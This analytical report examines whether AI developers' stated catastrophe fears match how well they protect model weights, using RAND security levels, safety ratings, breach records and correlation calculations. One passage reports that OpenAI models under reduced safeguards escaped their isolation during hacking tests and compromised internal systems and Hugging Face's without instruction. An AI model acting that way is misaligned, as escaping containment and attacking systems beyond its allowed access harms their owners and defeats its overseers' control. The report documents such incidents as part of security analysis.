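The hacking abilities that worried OpenAI in August 2026 also led it to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3 and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

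Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stronger protection of model weights and isolated test environments among the new requirements for work on Astra and similar models. This is better evidence than OpenAI's 2025 assurance because it describes a change in practice. But "stronger" is relative to OpenAI's earlier security, which Stein-Perlman could only guess at, so we can't tell from this which attackers OpenAI can now stop.

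### Declared danger as a measure of belief

These cases suggest that we could also test whether companies act on their beliefs by using the danger level a company declares for a particular model, instead of its leader's catastrophe estimate.

A company's declaration that its current model might help extremists make biological weapons is much more relevant to decisions about security than an estimate that covers every route to catastrophe. The declaration concerns one harm from one set of weights, and a thief could cause that harm. The company is conceding that, for this model, the chance of a theft leading to catastrophe is not negligible.

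A declaration also commits a company to more than an interview answer does, because a company that declares a higher danger level has to do more work under its own framework and invites people to check whether it has done so. The company makes the declaration as an institution, so we do not have to decide whether to use Hassabis's or Pichai's opinion.

Declarations also allow before-and-after comparisons within one company. Anthropic moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 when it could no longer rule out danger. OpenAI says it added security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it applied the same principle to Astra. Such comparisons remove differences between companies that are unrelated to belief, such as Google's experience running secure infrastructure. They can still mislead, because the declared danger may explain only part of a change. OpenAI,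 for example, was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Companies often declare a level because they cannot rule it out, so a declaration does not show that they believe the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, but it might have thought it only 10% likely that the model had crossed the threshold.

A more serious problem is that a company chooses when to declare. Since a declaration creates expensive obligations, a company with poor security has a reason to delay it, while a company whose protections are ready can be open. Good security might then lead to the declaration, whereas the test assumes that the declaration leads to good security. Stein-Perlman thought the companies had not shown that their previous models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, so some of them may have declared late. Companies can also change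 the rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a leading company will modify or ignore a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously risky model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold.

The four companies' 2025 declarations were too similar to rank the companies by. They could show whether each company's security matched the danger it had announced, and by Stein-Perlman's standard only Anthropic had a believable claim to have come close. If belief in this particular danger determined security, the four companies should have had roughly the same protection. But the security they claimed ranged from SL2 to something near SL3 or above, so other things must have mattered too, unless the companies privately disagreed about how dangerous their models were.

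To check whether a company protects a model as its own assessment requires, the danger it declares for that model is a better measure than its leaders' catastrophe estimates. The leaders' estimates are still needed to judge whether they mean what they say about catastrophe, because a leader may consider today's models fairly harmless and still expect disaster from later ones.

### The price of candor

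Anthropic's admission that it cannot stop determined states makes its security look worse than a silent rival's if a reviewer draws no conclusion from the silence. If the reviewer initially gave each company a 10% chance of being able to keep such attackers out, Anthropic's chance would fall to about zero while the rival's stayed at 10%.

A careful reviewer would also lower the estimated chance that the silent company can stop states, because a company with such good security would have some reason to mention it. If half of the companies able to stop states would announce it, and no others would, silence reduces the chance from 10% to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%. That is still higher than the estimate for the honest company, although the silent company's security may be the same or worse.

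Whether disclosure helps or hurts a company's rating depends on the scoring method. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI give no credit for protections that a company keeps secret, so a company that stays silent scores lower. Disclosure can hurt when reviewers start from a company's reputation and deduct points for known failures. Press coverage can also penalize companies for failures they disclose. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for biological weapons had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months, and The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A competitor that had the same fault but published no risk report would have avoided the headline.

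Being specific has a similar drawback. Because Anthropic had published a list of the attackers it meant to stop, critics could argue that it was probably missing its own standard, an argument they couldn't make about OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risk. In 2025, a reviewer who accepted companies' claims without checking them would have put xAI, which made the boldest claim, well above Google DeepMind, which made the most believable one.

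Candor can also help a company. The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which outsiders cannot check. Some omissions are sensible, because details that help a reviewer would also help a thief. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, for example, but has redacted its caveats about six of them.

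## Reviews that place OpenAI and Anthropic on the RAND scale

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. Stein-Perlman had compared companies' claims with the same scale in 2025, but Anthropic says the new reviews come from RAND, which designed the scale. The similar ratings fit poorly with the idea that belief in danger leads to better weight security, because the two companies' leaders differ on the danger. Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome as high as 25%, while Altman refuses to give a number and calls the odds of extinction "very low".

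### Where the placement comes from

The newspaper attributed the placement to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters reported in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that it could not verify the story and that neither company immediately answered its questions. The Reuters account does not include the date of the reviews or the security measures the reviewers examined.

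The sources' anonymity casts more doubt on the exact level than on the general conclusion. Anthropic had already admitted in its August risk report that it cannot stop determined states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3, but did not explain the rating. An SL4 rating for either company would have been surprising, but it is much less certain whether they have fully reached SL3.

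The phrase "at or just below" could also mean that both companies had reached SL3, that both had narrowly missed it, or that only one had reached it. In the last case, there would be a real difference between the companies that readers couldn't detect from the phrase.

### What SL3 does and does not stop

A company at SL3 can probably stop criminals, industrial spies and disloyal employees, but it would probably fail against an intelligence agency that targeted it specifically. The agency could use software flaws that nobody else knows about, recruit someone with access, or tamper with equipment before delivery. It could also send people into the building, and RAND's scale covers physical theft as well as hacking.

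Even the attackers that SL3 should stop might succeed if enough of them try. If a company has an 80% chance of stopping any one criminal gang, and five gangs attack independently, its chance of stopping all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A company just below SL3 presumably lacks some of the protections that RAND expects at SL3. Anthropic's most likely gap is in protection against the insiders whom its ASL-3 standard excludes. OpenAI has published too little to support a similar guess.

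SL3 may also be getting harder to maintain. RAND defines its classes of attacker partly by their budgets, and AI is making attacks cheaper and faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If AI tools made operations five times cheaper, one that used to cost $5 million would fall within the $1 million budget of RAND's SL3 attackers. A company that kept the same defenses could then fall below SL3.

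A single level for a whole company also hides differences between its models. The same essay points out that developers keep some internal models that are more dangerous than their public ones, such as versions without built-in safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The author wants companies to protect the riskiest of these at roughly SL4 or better. A company could be guarding them more closely than its other models, or less closely because researchers need to use them every day, and its overall level would not show which.

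### What two former officials say

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her statement is the strongest public support for the placement because she is a named source and has studied both companies' security practices. But she may have relied on the same reviews as the anonymous sources, in which case her account is not independent of theirs.

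Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, and a company cannot easily make up the lost time by spending more money.

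Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also said their spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a retelling of the story on a small technology news site.

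If Neuberger is right about this mismatch, it is evidence that the leaders do not fully mean what they say, or that something prevents them from acting on it. But the retelling includes no spending figures, so readers cannot check its size. It is also hard to say how much a worried company should spend, because that depends on how much of the danger its leaders think comes from theft.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar argument and notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. The companies have spent most of the money they raised on computing power. Because their leaders talk publicly about catastrophe, the author thinks it is reasonable to expect the companies to use their resources to help prevent one, for example by funding research on stronger security. Neither company can plausibly claim that it lacks the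 money to protect its weights, even though a valuation is not cash.

Neuberger's call for a legal requirement fits the more charitable explanation that competition keeps worried leaders from protecting their weights better. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that pressure. Rosen also wants the government to be more involved, because it could give companies classified threat assessments and specialized expertise. Both women have national security backgrounds, which may incline them toward a role for government but also give them good reason to know what foreign spies can do.

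### Anthropic's objection

According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact level, because an outsider cannot easily tell how quickly Anthropic's staff respond to an alarm, or whether the rule that a second person must approve access covers every copy of the weights. If these defenses are better than they look from outside, RAND may have placed the company too low.

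But outsiders can miss weaknesses too. They would not know about a forgotten server with an old password, or an exemption managers granted to a busy research team. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it still needed to reduce exceptions to its controls. Companies also tend to disclose more about their defenses than about the weaknesses in them, which is some reason to expect that a closer look would lower a rating.

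*When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes an April 2025 report that also found weak security. Gladstone AI, the company behind the report, had unusual inside access and found serious weaknesses at every level of model development, including some that would let an attacker paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. It also judged that Chinese intelligence agencies could probably already access important secrets, including model weights. These findings are about leading AI companies in general and are more than a year old, so they don't show whether RAND placed Anthropic correctly. But they are a reason not to assume that inside access would have produced a better result.

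Anthropic's reply also does not contradict the main conclusion. *OpenAI και Anthropic* (Κυανούρας, 2026), a Greek account of the story, reports that the company accepts it must invest more to counter advanced state threats. The company considers protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires cooperation between companies and government. So Anthropic may disagree with RAND about whether it has reached SL3, but it does not claim to have reached SL4.

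Anthropic could settle the disagreement by letting RAND inspect its systems and publish only the resulting security level. This would answer Anthropic's own objection and reveal little that thieves could use. On the day the story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for developers to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems. He was talking about assessing models' capabilities and safety measures, but evaluators could use similar access to check weight security.

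### Two leaders, one result

OpenAI and Anthropic are a good comparison because they have similar businesses and neither has a parent company like Google with decades of experience running secure infrastructure. If a leader's estimate had a large effect on weight security, Anthropic should protect its weights clearly better than OpenAI does.

However, RAND's scale could easily hide a smaller difference, because the reference attacker's budget jumps from $1 million at SL3 to $10 million at SL4. Suppose one company could stop operations costing up to $2 million and another could stop operations costing up to $8 million. Both would be at SL3, although stealing the second company's weights would cost four times as much.

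Leading developers are unlikely to be as low as SL1, and SL4 and SL5 are very hard to reach. Most will therefore be at SL2 or SL3 and will often have the same rating.

Such a tie is weak evidence about whether leaders' beliefs affect security, as an example with invented figures shows. If beliefs make no difference, and each company has a 70% chance of being at SL3 and is otherwise at SL2, the two companies would tie 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If beliefs do make a difference, and a company with a very worried leader has an 85% chance of being at SL3 while its rival has a 60% chance, they would tie 57% of the time (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4). A tie is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is hardly any evidence about whether belief has an effect of this size.

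The placement is better evidence against a large effect, in which a company with a worried leader reaches SL4 while its rivals stop at SL3. If, as in the earlier example, 30% of companies with worried leaders would reach SL4 and 5% of the others would, then learning that a company has not reached SL4 multiplies the odds that its leader is worried by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. That should somewhat lower our confidence that the leader is worried, but it is far from proof of insincerity.

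Comparing individual security measures might reveal differences that a comparison of overall levels misses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's block on unapproved programs is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are close to another SL4 measure, but it enforces them through its network rather than through hardware. The paper reports some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps, but less public detail about them. Anthropic may therefore be ahead in some respects, or it may just have disclosed more.

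A company's failure to keep state hackers out is also weak evidence that its leader does not care. On the same day as the story about OpenAI and Anthropic, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Those agencies take foreign spies seriously and have been defending against them for much longer than any AI company has.

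### Reported breaches

Breaches are another way to judge the two companies' security, but most of the publicly known ones did not involve weights. A developer can cut off unauthorized users who reach a model through its servers, but it can't stop a thief who has the weights from using them.

| Company and date | What happened | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker reportedly broke into its internal messaging system | Private information about its technology |
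| Anthropic, March 2026 | It misconfigured the system that manages its website content | Early information about Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | It published source code by mistake | The code of its programming tool, Claude Code |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Unauthorized users got in through a contractor's access | Use of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An internal menu of models accidentally went live | Brief use of the unreleased GPT-5.5 |

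The first four cases come from *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The last comes from a weaker source, Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, which reports that OpenAI did not expose any weights.

The April case is the most embarrassing for Anthropic because unauthorized users reached the restricted model on the day the company launched a program to give selected organizations access. This appears to be the incident in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the intruders did not get any weights. It shows poor control over who could use a dangerous model, but stealing the weights would have required defeating other protections.

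If we judged the companies by these incidents alone, Anthropic would look worse, with three in about two months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that Anthropic's incidents are more worrying than OpenAI's 2023 breach and show a low baseline of security. They are some evidence of carelessness, which might extend to the weights. But two were publishing mistakes and the third involved a contractor's access, so none tested the systems that hold the weights. The number of known incidents also depends on how many a company notices and admits.

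OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a different kind of incident that may be more relevant. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Isolation is one of the main defenses against theft at the higher RAND levels, and here it failed against an attacker already inside. Whether a similar attacker could have reached the weights depends on how well OpenAI separates the weights from the rest of its research systems.

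None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights, but that is only mildly reassuring because a competent spy would try not to leave evidence. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic caused the public alarm in September, says he is 90% sure that both companies have Chinese spies on their staff, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is a personal estimate, and a spy at a company does not necessarily have access to its weights. But if Coxon is right, the insiders whom Anthropic excludes from its security standard are a pressing danger.

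Foreign competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this through distillation, collecting a model's answers and using them to train another model (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A company with perfectly protected weights could still lose some of its advantage this way, so distillation is not evidence of poor weight security.

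### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Both companies have been hiring people who used to work on espionage. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. These details come from Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, which summarizes another *Financial Times* article.

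Anthropic's hires address the threat from insiders, the group its security standard handles worst. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and warns that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. But two members of its national security advisory council, former senator Roy Blunt and former CIA deputy director David Cohen, may be as useful for government relations as for protecting the weights.

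Both companies are hiring a few former intelligence officers, so the hiring does not clearly distinguish the more worried leader from the less worried one. The salaries are also a small expense for companies of this size. Isolated networks and strict limits on researchers' access would be a far greater burden, mainly because they would slow work down, so adopting them would be better evidence of how seriously a leader takes the danger.

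There is also some evidence that commercial concerns prompted OpenAI's improvements. In 2025 it began isolating sensitive information and added biometric checks at its offices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The changes followed OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had copied its models. A person close to the company's security team said the episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous". A company that believed catastrophe was very unlikely would have had the same reason to react.

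Meta has taken similar precautions. Constantin reports that its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Zuckerberg has called some of the main fears about AI theoretical, so a leader evidently does not need a high catastrophe estimate to restrict access to the company's most valuable research.

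## The estimates and the ratings side by side

Companies whose leaders give higher catastrophe estimates tend to score better in AI Lab Watch's security category and in the overall index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but slightly worse in SaferAI's ratings of security measures. Each result depends heavily on one or two companies. The link with AI Lab Watch's security scores also disappears when we compare only the four companies that said in 2025 that their models might help extremists build biological weapons.

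### The combined table

The ratings measure different things. AI Lab Watch scored preparation for the most capable attackers, SaferAI scored written promises, and the RAND scale grades actual protection. FLI's overall score covers safety in general, so it appears only for comparison.

A copy of the AI Lab Watch site from July 13, 2025 (AI Lab Watch, 2025) settles the earlier doubt about its scores. It has the company names above the columns, confirming that Google DeepMind got 5% for security and Anthropic got 3%.

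| Company | Leader's tier | AI Lab Watch security, September 2025 | SaferAI security measures, December 2025 | Reported RAND level, December 2026 | FLI overall (out of 4.3), July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1: high number | 3% | 40% | At or just below SL3 | 2.66 |
| xAI | 2: slightly lower number | 0% | 0% | None | 0.65 |
| OpenAI | 3: acknowledged, no number | 0% | 40% | At or just below SL3 | 2.28 |
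| Google DeepMind | 3: acknowledged, no number | 5% | Missing | None | 2.01 |
| Z.ai | 3: acknowledged, no number | Not rated | No framework | None | 0.88 |
| Meta | 4: seldom mentioned or dismissed | 0% | 10% | None | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 4: seldom mentioned or dismissed | 0% | 49% | None | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4: seldom mentioned or dismissed | Not rated | No framework | None | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 4: seldom mentioned or dismissed | 0% | No framework | None | 0.47 |
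| Mistral | 4: seldom mentioned or dismissed | Not rated | No framework | None | 0.33 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a reported RAND level, and it is the same for both, so a correlation can't be calculated for that column. The other three columns have enough scores to calculate one. None of the raters has published such a correlation, so those below are new calculations from the scores and tiers in the table.

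### Working out the correlation for AI Lab Watch

To calculate a rank correlation, we rank the seven companies twice, once by their leaders' tiers and once by their security scores. Companies that tie share the average of the places they occupy. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek occupy places 5 to 7 on the leaders' list, for example, so each gets rank 6. We then subtract the average rank, 4, from every rank and multiply each company's two results.

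| Company | Rank by tier | Rank by security | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | −3 × −2 = 6 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 | −2 × 1 = −2 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 5 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 × −3 = 1.5 |
| Meta | 6 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The products add up to 11. We divide this total by the largest total that rankings with this much spread could give. The squared differences from 4 add up to 25.5 for the tiers and 18 for security, so the correlation is 11 ÷ √(25.5 × 18), or about 0.51. A shortcut formula in many textbooks would give 0.62, but it assumes there are no ties.

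The correlation of 0.51 could easily have arisen by chance. There are 42 ways to give the 5% score to one of the seven companies and the 3% score to another (7 × 6). Six of them produce a correlation at least that high, so assigning the two scores at random would do so about 14% of the time. In all six, Anthropic gets one of the two scores.

The result also depends on how we assign leaders to tiers. The correlation falls to 0.45 if we put Amodei and Musk in the same tier, and to 0.37 if we put Musk first because he thinks humans will very likely lose control of AI.

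### The floor effect

Five of the seven companies scored zero on security, a severe floor effect, so the scores don't show how those five differ. Seven companies make 21 pairs, and in 10 of them both companies scored zero. In another pair, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the leaders are in the same tier. The other 10 pairs can test the prediction, and eight support it while two contradict it. All 10 include Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

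The floor also limits how strong the evidence could have been. Even if the scores had fitted the prediction as well as possible, with Anthropic at 5% and xAI at 3%, the correlation would have been only 0.84. That exact result would arise by chance one time in 42.

The two scores above zero are rough. Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores were largely judgment calls. If he had given Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same score, the correlation would have been 0.58, and if he had reversed their scores, it would have been 0.63.

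The site's overall scores, which range from 1% for DeepSeek to 27% for Anthropic, avoid the floor and give a correlation of 0.62 with the leaders' estimates. But security made up only 12% of the overall score, so this higher correlation mainly reflects other kinds of safety work.

### The same calculation for the other ratings

SaferAI's scores for security measures have no such floor, and their relationship to the tiers is in the opposite direction. For the five companies that have both a tier and a score, the correlation is −0.26. Microsoft has the highest score of the five although Nadella is in the lowest tier, and xAI has the lowest score although Musk is in the second tier.

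Google DeepMind's missing score could not change the correlation much. Its tier is exactly in the middle of the six, and the correlation would be between −0.34 and −0.19 wherever its score fell among the others. Amazon had SaferAI's highest score, 74%, but its leaders have no tier. If they belong in the lowest tier, adding Amazon to the original five companies would lower the correlation to −0.46.

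A negative correlation among five companies could also easily be due to chance. Still, two ratings that both concern weight security should agree to some extent, and the correlation between AI Lab Watch's security scores and SaferAI's is only 0.18 for the five companies that both rate. This is partly because four of the five scored zero on AI Lab Watch, but it also means that the answer depends largely on which rating is used.

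Stelling and colleagues found a similar disagreement in the overall ratings. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in their rating, but much lower in those by AI Lab Watch and FLI. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, and argue that the ratings complement each other because they measure different parts of safety.

FLI's overall scores give a correlation of 0.58 for nine companies. If we assigned the tiers to the companies at random, we would get a correlation at least this high about 5% of the time, so this is the least likely of the three results to be due to chance. It is also the least relevant, because the overall score hardly reflects weight security.

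### The companies that decide the result

Leaving out one company at a time shows how much the correlations depend on it.

| Company left out | AI Lab Watch security | FLI overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| xAI | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Anthropic supports the prediction most strongly. Amodei has given the highest estimate of any current leader in the comparison, and his company came second on AI Lab Watch and first on FLI's index. Without Anthropic, the AI Lab Watch correlation falls to 0.28.

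But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its closest counterpart, is small or absent in the security ratings. Both scored 40% for security measures and 25% for evidence that the measures are sufficient, and they tied again for having outsiders verify this. Their reported RAND levels are also the same. The only gap is three percentage points, on AI Lab Watch.

xAI fits the prediction worst. Musk is one of only two leaders with a numerical estimate, and his company scored zero for security in both ratings. SaferAI gave higher scores to Microsoft and Meta, whose leaders seem much less worried. Leaving out xAI would raise the FLI correlation to 0.82, or to 0.87 if we also moved Zhang of Z.ai to the lowest tier. But there is no good reason to leave it out, because a worried leader whose company scores badly on security should count against the prediction.

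Even so, xAI's zeros may reflect missing detail more than missing protection, although the company's other lapses make good security less likely.

The two companies whose leaders gave numbers are in the predicted order. Amodei's estimate is higher than Musk's, and Anthropic beat xAI in all three ratings that cover both. This is weak support, because two companies have a 50% chance of being in the right order by luck. The ratings are also not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

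Google DeepMind had the top AI Lab Watch security score, but Hassabis has given no number for his catastrophe estimate. We placed him in the third tier partly by convention. If his private estimate is higher than Amodei's, ranking him first would raise the correlation from 0.51 to 0.83, a larger change than leaving out any single company would cause.

Google DeepMind's top score is also less impressive than it sounds. Stein-Perlman commented that an earlier version of its framework linked security levels to dangerous capabilities "but the security levels are low". The company may have scored above zero mainly because it had written down specific levels.

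### Other explanations for the pattern

Companies whose leaders are more worried about catastrophe may have something else in common that improves their security, so even a strong correlation would not show that the worry itself improves it. Five other explanations seem plausible, and the scores allow a rough check of each.

Google's older security organization could explain why Google DeepMind came first on AI Lab Watch, regardless of what Hassabis thinks about catastrophe. Established security organizations may also explain SaferAI's high scores for the cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon checks some of its protections with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended.

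Microsoft and Naver are exceptions. Microsoft got zero on AI Lab Watch despite its security experience, and SaferAI gave Naver, which also sells cloud computing, 0% for measures. Experience in security probably helps a company describe its controls in detail, but it does not make the company prepare for a top-priority attack by a foreign state.

**Company size** explains little of the difference in scores. Of the seven companies on AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are very large or part of a very large company. One of these three scored above zero, as did one of the four smaller companies. SaferAI gave Meta 10% for its measures and Microsoft 49%, although both are very large. A large company can afford good security more easily, but the scores do not show that size alone produces it.

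**Having a valuable model to protect** is a much stronger rival explanation. Stolen weights are worth more when the model is among the best, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that companies spend billions of dollars to develop such models. Better models also attract more capable thieves. Constantin reports that the head of Strider, an intelligence company, thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. A company with such a model needs strong security even if its leader expects AI to turn out well.

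We cannot separate this explanation from leaders' beliefs by comparing all seven companies on AI Lab Watch, because the four that had warned about their models' biological capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) are also the four whose leaders are in the top three tiers. The leaders of the other three companies are all in the lowest tier.

The fairest comparison, however, is among the four companies that all had powerful models. The correlation among them is −0.06, which is practically zero, so the companies with more worried leaders did not score better. The correlation of 0.51 therefore comes from the difference between these four companies and the other three, and it could be due to the value of their models as easily as to their leaders' fears. Four companies are too few to rule out an effect of belief.

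**Willingness to disclose** could affect both the leaders' estimates and the security ratings. A leader who speaks openly about catastrophe may run a company that publishes more about its security, which would help it in ratings based on public information. AI Lab Watch scored disclosure directly, rating how well companies share information about risks, incidents and their models' capabilities. In July 2025, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek got zero.

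The correlation between these disclosure scores and the leaders' tiers is 0.93, so the tiers predict how much a company discloses far better than they predict its security. This makes sense because the tiers record what leaders have said in public, and a leader who answers questions about p(doom) is being fairly open. But disclosure does not fully explain the security ratings, since Google DeepMind shared much less than xAI or OpenAI and still came first for security.

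Open-weight developers raise the correlation. Meta and DeepSeek, which had published the weights of their main models by 2025, both scored zero and have leaders in the lowest tier. Without them, the AI Lab Watch correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.29.

The low scores of companies that publish their model weights could still reflect their leaders' beliefs indirectly, since a leader who feared catastrophe might refuse to publish the weights.

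### Following each company over time

Comparing AI companies at a single point in time is unlikely to settle the question, because there are too few of them. By a standard approximation, a study would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Fewer than 29 companies develop leading models, and they differ in many ways besides their leaders' estimates.

A better design would compare each company with its own past. It would treat a company's security in a given year as the sum of four parts:

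security = company's baseline + b × leader's estimate + c × value of its models + changes that affect every company

Here b is the effect we want to know. The baseline includes anything about a company that stays roughly the same, such as Google's long experience. It drops out when we look only at how a company's security changes from one year to the next. Comparing that change with other companies' changes in the same year removes the effect of events that hit every company, such as a new law or a wave of attacks.

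Suppose one company replaces its chief executive with someone much more worried about catastrophe, while a similar company keeps the same leader. An auditor could count how many of RAND's 38 ways to steal weights each company could stop a criminal gang from using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the count rose over two years from 20 to 28 at the first company and from 22 to 26 at the second. The first company's larger gain would be fairly good evidence that a leader's beliefs affect security, provided the two companies' models had become more valuable at about the same rate. A count like this would also show differences that a single RAND level hides.

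Existing ratings do not allow such a study. AI Lab Watch comes closest because it had a separate security score, but it ran in its final form for only a few months. Between July 13 and the last version in September 2025, its scores for preventing misuse rose from 12% to 14% for Anthropic and from 5% to 9% for OpenAI, while the security scores did not change.

SaferAI has rated companies in several rounds, but it changed its method after the first. Part of the early progress was only that companies started writing down their plans, which SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor they "weren't even" doing at first. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their current method fixed, so later rounds should be easier to compare. They also suggest using case studies and interviews to check whether companies with better written commitments have better practices, which would help even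 more.

FLI's index has the longest record, but it helps little here because it doesn't grade weight security separately. The index has also changed, from 42 indicators in the first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, to 37 now. Anthropic's score rose from 2.13 in the first edition to 2.64 in July 2025 and has hardly changed since.

The index shows how unstable a correlation between companies can be. Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. With the same tiers both times, the correlation was 0.85 in December and 0.48 in July. Most of the drop is due to xAI, whose score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The December result alone would have looked like strong evidence that worried leaders run safer companies.

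The leaders' estimates have also changed too little to explain changes in security. Amodei gave the same range in 2023 and 2026, though Anthropic's security improved a great deal in between. The timing of its ASL-3 protections suggests that the growing danger and value of its models explain the improvement better.

OpenAI is a slightly better test because Altman's public warnings became milder after 2023. If his estimate drove security, we might expect OpenAI to have relaxed its protections or at least improved them slowly. Instead, it tightened them in 2025 and again in 2026. This is only modest evidence against the prediction, because a milder tone may not mean a lower private estimate. OpenAI's models also became much more valuable, which could have led the company to tighten security even if Altman was less worried.

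Musk's estimate may have fallen from as much as 20% to about 10% by September 2026, but the new figure is within his old range, so he may not have changed his mind. The latest FLI scores are based on evidence only up to June, and no later rating covers xAI's weight security.

The companies could supply much of the missing history, since they should have records of when they introduced each control, who had access to the weights and which tests their defenses failed. An auditor with those records could work out each company's level on the RAND scale for past years and publish only that. Past estimates are harder to recover, because Hassabis, for example, could not now reliably say what number he would have given in 2023. Interviewers could start asking every leader the same question once a year, using the same definition of catastrophe and covering the same number of years.

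## What public information can and cannot show about weight security

Weight security is hard to rate from outside because the details that would convince a reviewer could also help a thief. By contrast, anyone can test how easily a public chatbot gives dangerous answers, and a company can publish its whistleblowing policy without revealing anything sensitive. A company that says little about its weight security may be keeping good defenses secret, or it may have few defenses. Reviewers who rely on public information have to decide how to score the missing information, and their choice can make leaders' estimates and weight security appear related when they are not.

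### Careful silence and neglect

Outsiders have few other ways to judge a company's security. Trying to break in without permission would be a crime, and they cannot wait to see which companies lose their weights, because a theft may never become known. The Future of Life Institute therefore says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights.

Some details are much more useful to a thief than others. If a company published its exact limit on outgoing data, a thief would know how slowly to copy the weights to avoid setting off an alarm. If it published a list of employees exempt from security rules, a thief would know whose accounts to attack first. But a thief learns almost nothing from being told that a company encrypts its weights or aims to stop criminal gangs.

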